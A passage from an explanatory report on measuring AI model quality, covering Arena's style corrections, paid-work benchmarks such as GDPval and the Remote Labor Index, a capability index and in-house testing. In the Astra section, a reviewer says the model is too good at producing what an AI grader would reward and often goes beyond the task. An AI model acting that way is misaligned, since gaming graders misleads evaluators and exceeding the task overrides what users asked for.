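P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − γ(x_A − x_B))/400)),

where γ is the effect of style in rating points, estimated from the votes. Suppose A beats B 57% of the time, but its longer and more heavily formatted answers are worth 50 points by themselves. The adjusted ratings of A and B would then be equal.

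The correction makes it harder to climb the leaderboard with emoticons and bullet points, but it accounts only for what Arena measures. It also requires a judgement about what counts as mere style. Clear headings can make a long answer more useful, and correcting for formatting may remove some of the credit a model gets for them.

Arena uses the same method for other biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats on the site into match-ups in March 2026. Voters in these match-ups favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Many entries now include the effort level in the model's name, such as "gpt-6-astra-max", so readers can see what they are comparing.

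In June, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents. It uses votes as well as signs of success or trouble during real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. These measures can also be flawed. The first "steerability" score counted only how well a model recovered after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

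### High scores and poor reviews for GPT-6.2 Astra

Voters liked the experimental version of Llama 4 more than the released version's performance justified. By contrast, in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but many of its first users disliked it.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected mostly negative reactions to the model. He describes Astra as very intelligent but unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thinks it is too good at producing what an AI grader would reward and often goes beyond the task.

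Individual reviews were mixed. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the developer Theo Browne called Astra OpenAI's worst model release ever. Browne also praised its improved code and its work on games and 3D graphics. In 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), a reviewer who tried the model thought the criticism was somewhat unfair.

Like the complaints about Claude Code, these reports are weak evidence of what most users think, because unhappy people are more likely to post. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2% of them post, while 10% of the dissatisfied users do, there will be 14 positive posts and 30 negative ones. About two thirds of the posts will be negative, although most users are satisfied. The reviewers also knew which model they were using and could read each other's opinions. OpenAI pointed out that some of them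 had tested a version from before its final changes.

Users' standards also rise over time. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, people became steadily more likely to say that both answers were bad, even though the models had not changed. For 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Complaints about a new model may therefore partly reflect higher expectations. But rising standards affect all models, so they can't explain why one model gets worse reviews than others released at about the same time.

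The complaints about Astra deserve some weight because they are specific and OpenAI partly agreed with them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at launch that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Most benchmarks would not detect this problem, because their tasks usually state what the model should produce and the grader checks only the result. A model loses no points for a confusing progress report, or for needing three corrections when the user's request was vague.

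Some test results also point the other way. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of its GDPx benchmark, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2. Much of Astra's lead came from asking permission before acting and protecting personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz doubts that the benchmark measures what matters. A model could ask permission in those tasks and still misunderstand a programmer's request, so the score doesn't refute the complaints. Counting how often users correct each model in ordinary sessions, as Arena's agent leaderboard does, would test the complaints more directly.

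## Benchmarks built from paid work, and tests of whether rankings carry over

Arena votes show which answers people prefer, but an employer or client needs work good enough to use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, three groups each released a benchmark based on paid work. GDPval covers 44 occupations, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law.

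These benchmarks are the best evidence that scores predict usefulness. Professionals supplied the tasks, the standard for success resembles a client's, and models that lead on general benchmarks have tended to lead on these too. But the same model can get very different results on two of them. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks and completed only 2.5% of RLI projects.

### Where the tasks come from and who grades them

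For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and international standards found online.

Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. They read the request and rank the unlabelled results, one of which is by a human expert. A model succeeds if its work is as good as the expert's or better. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest success rate, 47.6%. A rival company makes that model, so there is no sign that OpenAI designed the test to favour its own.

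The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from past projects bought from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The 240 projects took the freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, though half cost $200 or less. In one project, the client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold.

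In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), three people compare the AI's work with a freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Of the first six agents tested, the best, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects (six), and the lowest scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.8% (two). The first RLI ranking meant very little because only four projects separated the top agent from the bottom one.

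The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the projects would agree 94% of the time.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for experts. Teams of professionals acted out 33 projects over five to ten days each, producing emails, spreadsheets and other documents, with an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that a model must complete using these files. One short task asks for a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in the company's annual accounts.

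An AI judge checks the answer against about four criteria, and the answer must meet all of them. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of individual criteria. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0% and GPT-5.2 second with 23.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The task writers could test their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then revise them to make them harder. Those three models all scored about 18%. The two top-scoring models were not used this way. Choosing tasks partly because certain models fail them will underrate those models relative to others, which may be why the smaller Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro.

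| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts, based on their own work | Finished freelance projects | Experts, using files from acted-out projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 1 to 2 hours |
| Grader | Professionals in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators | An AI judge |
| Success | As good as the expert's work, or better | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | Every criterion met |
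| First top score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Later top score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

Scores on benchmarks built from paid work also depend on settings. GDPval scores rose with reasoning effort, and a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by five points. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran APEX-Agents tasks at each model's default effort and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses maximum reasoning.

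### High on GDPval, very low on the Remote Labor Index

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at xhigh effort and 2.5% on RLI at medium effort. The difference in effort can't explain much of the gap, because no model tested on RLI by February 2026 had scored above 4.2%.

The kind of work explains more, because GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as documents, spreadsheets or slides, while RLI has more video, 3D models, architecture and design. This is partly because RLI's organisers chose projects whose results evaluators could inspect in a web browser. Some of the early failures were basic. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. The few successes included reports, logos, sound editing and interactive charts, so models did better where RLI resembled GDPval.

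RLI projects also have more parts that can go wrong. If a project needs five acceptable files and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, all five will be acceptable in only 3% of attempts. In GDPval, by contrast, graders can prefer a model's report that contains a mistake if the expert's report is worse.

Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* offers another explanation, which is that GDPval describes its tasks in more detail than freelance briefs do. Patwardhan and colleagues did find that models do worse when the prompt gives less context. But RLI's organisers checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, so missing instructions are probably a smaller cause than the type of work.

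Project length may not explain the difference, even though RLI's projects take people four times as long. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models' success rates on RLI did not fall as the human time rose. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes.

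The early harness also limited models' scores. Agents originally had one hour per project and little professional software, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Epoch AI, 2026). The organisers had improved both by the time they tested Claude Opus 4.5, but it still scored only about 4%, so a poor harness wasn't the main reason for the low scores.

By mid-2026, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that critiqued the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and a better harness.

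Fable also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more. Fable's lead over Opus 4.8 is 18 projects, about two and a half times the standard error, so it is probably real. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be due to chance.

Fable's score was first reported as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Even if Fable had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6% and still come first.

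The organisers also tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from the human graders, although it ranked the models in a similar order (a correlation of 0.90). GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how a judge can go wrong. It included an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed, which a judge would discover only by opening the file in the right program.

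### Epoch AI's judgement in February 2026

Brand and Burnham expected progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they did not think even a perfect score would mean AI could take over the jobs.

Their main reason is that the tasks are too self-contained. Each is a single request, and the model can't ask the client what they want, show a draft or get feedback. The organisers have also removed private data and separated the task from the company's policies and other work. APEX-Agents is somewhat messier because it includes irrelevant files, but someone has still written out exactly what the model should produce.

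They expected models with high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time assigning and checking them. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that experts could save time by trying a model first and redoing the work themselves if it failed. They did not measure this in a workplace, and the developers in METR's first trial also expected to save time but worked more slowly with AI.

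The later RLI results fit the first half of Epoch AI's judgement. Newer models complete several times as many commissioned projects as 2025 models did, so a client with such projects could use more of the models' work. The results provide no evidence about the second half, because RLI excludes work that requires talking to a client or working in a team.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A buyer could ignore the details of individual benchmarks if one general ability determined success on all of them. Epoch AI bases its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on the strong correlation between scores in different fields.

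Averaging raw scores would not work, because 60% on a hard test can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one, and few models have taken every test. The ECI instead gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer chooses all the values together to match the known scores as closely as possible. Arena's ratings use a similar formula, with a rival model in place of the benchmark.

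For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. On the ECI, GPT-4o scores about 129 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's ECI predicts performance on paid work fairly well. Across the eleven models with both an ECI score and an RLI result, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.8. This somewhat overstates how well the ECI predicts RLI results, because the newest models also had the best RLI harness. Still, anyone who used the ECI to choose between a model from mid-2025 and one from mid-2026 would have picked the one that did better on the RLI's freelance projects.

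The correlation is much weaker among similar models, at only about 0.3 for the seven with ECI scores below 154. These models completed between two and nine RLI projects each, so chance alone could have mixed up their order.

Even with perfect measurements, a general index would be a weak guide to close choices. Suppose that the index and success at a particular job both follow a normal distribution across models, with a correlation of r. If one model leads another by d standard deviations on the index, the chance that it is also better at the job is

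Φ(rd/√(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With a correlation of 0.9, a lead of one standard deviation gives a 93% chance of being better at the job. A lead of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 56%, hardly better than tossing a coin. The small difference in general ability matters less than whatever makes each model good or bad at that job.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, have ECI scores of 158.6 and 161.0, with overlapping margins of error, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many RLI projects. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a similar case on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, where an AI judge compares models with each other. Claude Opus 5 was one point ahead of Fable 5 on the company's general index but more than 100 rating points ahead on the office tasks. If those ratings work like Arena's, the judge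 would prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's about 64% of the time.

### A competition with public and hidden tasks

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by researchers at IBM, argues that developers should rank AI agents by how well their results carry over to new tasks, not by their average score on known ones. Part of its evidence is a competition with 149 registered teams, in which public and hidden rankings had a correlation of −0.13 on one track.

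*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams built agents to answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a cooling machine its sensors could detect. All the teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition ranked their prompts and software, not models.

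The competition had a planning track, where teams changed how the agent broke a question into steps, and an execution track, where they changed how it carried out those steps. Teams saw their scores on 11 public tasks and could keep improving their entries. The organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with hidden results | 20 | 13 |
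| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The correlation of −0.13 between public execution scores and hidden performance comes from 13 teams, not 149. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval from about −0.64 to +0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only". The analysis of the competition concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance, but the data are too weak to show that because they are also compatible with a moderate positive correlation.

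A narrow range of scores is enough to explain the result. Each task is worth nine points, and if a team succeeds on about 55% of similar tasks, chance alone gives a score on 11 of them a standard deviation of up to 15 points. If the teams' true abilities had a standard deviation of ten points, the expected correlation between the two scores would be only

10²/(10² + 15²) ≈ 0.31.

With a standard deviation of five points, it would be 0.10. Both values lie well inside the interval around −0.13. The teams do seem to have been closer together in execution, where the combined scores of the 11 that completed both tracks spanned 16 points, compared with 27 in planning.

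The hidden tasks were not very different from the public ones either. One public task was to find all the events on a machine in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart was to find those from the first week of June. The rankings may really have failed to carry over, but chance is the simpler explanation.

The planning track supports a milder criticism, because its public ranking carried over to the hidden tasks to a considerable extent, with a correlation of 0.69. Average scores still fell by 11 points. Selecting each team's best public entry rewards lucky runs, as private testing did on Arena. Several teams also tied for first place in the public ranking, including one whose code was almost the same as the starter kit. Three of the top public entries scored 64%, 55% and 45% on the hidden tasks.

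Even the winner depended on how the organisers combined the scores. One component ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place.

### When the average hides a firm's own work

A ranking can fail to carry over because of noise, but also because a firm's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. Gans (2026) models the second case in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The difference in mix can matter a lot because AI is "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others that seem equally hard.

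The idea takes one line of algebra. Let ℓ be a model's failure rate on each type of task, p the share of that type in the benchmark and q its share in the firm's work. The firm's failure rate exceeds the benchmark's by

Σ (q − p)ℓ,

added up over all types of task. The sum is positive when the firm does more of the work that the model is bad at. A larger benchmark with the same mix would give the same misleading average more precisely.

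In this hypothetical example, half of the benchmark's tasks are reports and half are spreadsheets, while a firm's work is 20% reports and 80% spreadsheets.

| | Reports | Spreadsheets | Benchmark average | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 66% |
| Model B | 72% | 74% | 73% | 73.6% |

Model A leads on the benchmark by two points, but B scores almost eight points higher on this firm's mix of work. A is the better choice only if reports make up more than about 44% of the work. If the firm can use both models, it could send reports to A and spreadsheets to B, and 77% of the tasks would succeed.

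On APEX-Agents, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost identical averages, 18.3% and 18.4%. But GPT-5 scored higher on investment banking (27.3% to 18.8%) and Gemini scored higher on law (23.9% to 15.3%), so a bank and a law firm would have had good reason to choose different models. Each job has 160 tasks, and both gaps are more than twice their standard error if the results are independent.

Gans recommends that companies publish scores by type of task so that firms can apply their own weights. The weights should also reflect the value of the tasks. In the first RLI results, Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180.

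Gans's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often the problem changes a firm's best choice. If one model is better at every type of task, no set of weights can reverse the ranking. A much more capable model tends to be better at every type, so the problem mainly affects close rivals. Published categories may also be too broad. For example, a law firm that drafts leases can't assume that a score on corporate law applies to that work.

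### Testing models on one's own work

An organisation can instead test models on its own tasks. Epoch AI has done this with jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first in October with an average of 65% on the grading criteria.

A model can meet 65% of the criteria without finishing 65% of the tasks. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria but fully passed only 24.0% of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on Epoch AI's tasks. None met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

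After using public benchmarks to rule out weak models, a company should draw tasks at random from recent work, because staff who pick them by hand may choose the interesting ones. Each model should get the files a new employee would get and run in the app and at the effort setting the company plans to use. The people who normally approve the work should grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Their standard may be stricter than an automated check, as the maintainers' was with SWE-bench. If the company keeps the tasks private, it can reuse them for the next model.

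The number of tasks needed depends mostly on how close the models are. Suppose both models try the same tasks. Let d be the share of tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails, and δ the true difference between the success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed is about

n = 7.85(d − δ²)/δ².

| True difference in success rate | Tasks needed if results differ on 20% of tasks | Tasks needed if results differ on 40% of tasks |
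|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 150 | 310 |
| 15 points | 60 | 130 |

A department that can grade 60 tasks will usually detect a 15-point gap between two models if they mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, but it is very unlikely to detect a 5-point gap. Grading each result on a quality scale, instead of only pass or fail, can reveal smaller differences.

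Few organisations can grade thousands of tasks, but they don't need to. If two models score within five points of each other on a reasonable test, picking the worse one means at most a few extra failures per hundred tasks, so an organisation can choose by cost or speed. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran models three times on each of 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 57. The test can't show which model writes the best code, but the full set of runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was also the fastest, with a median of 5.4 minutes per run.
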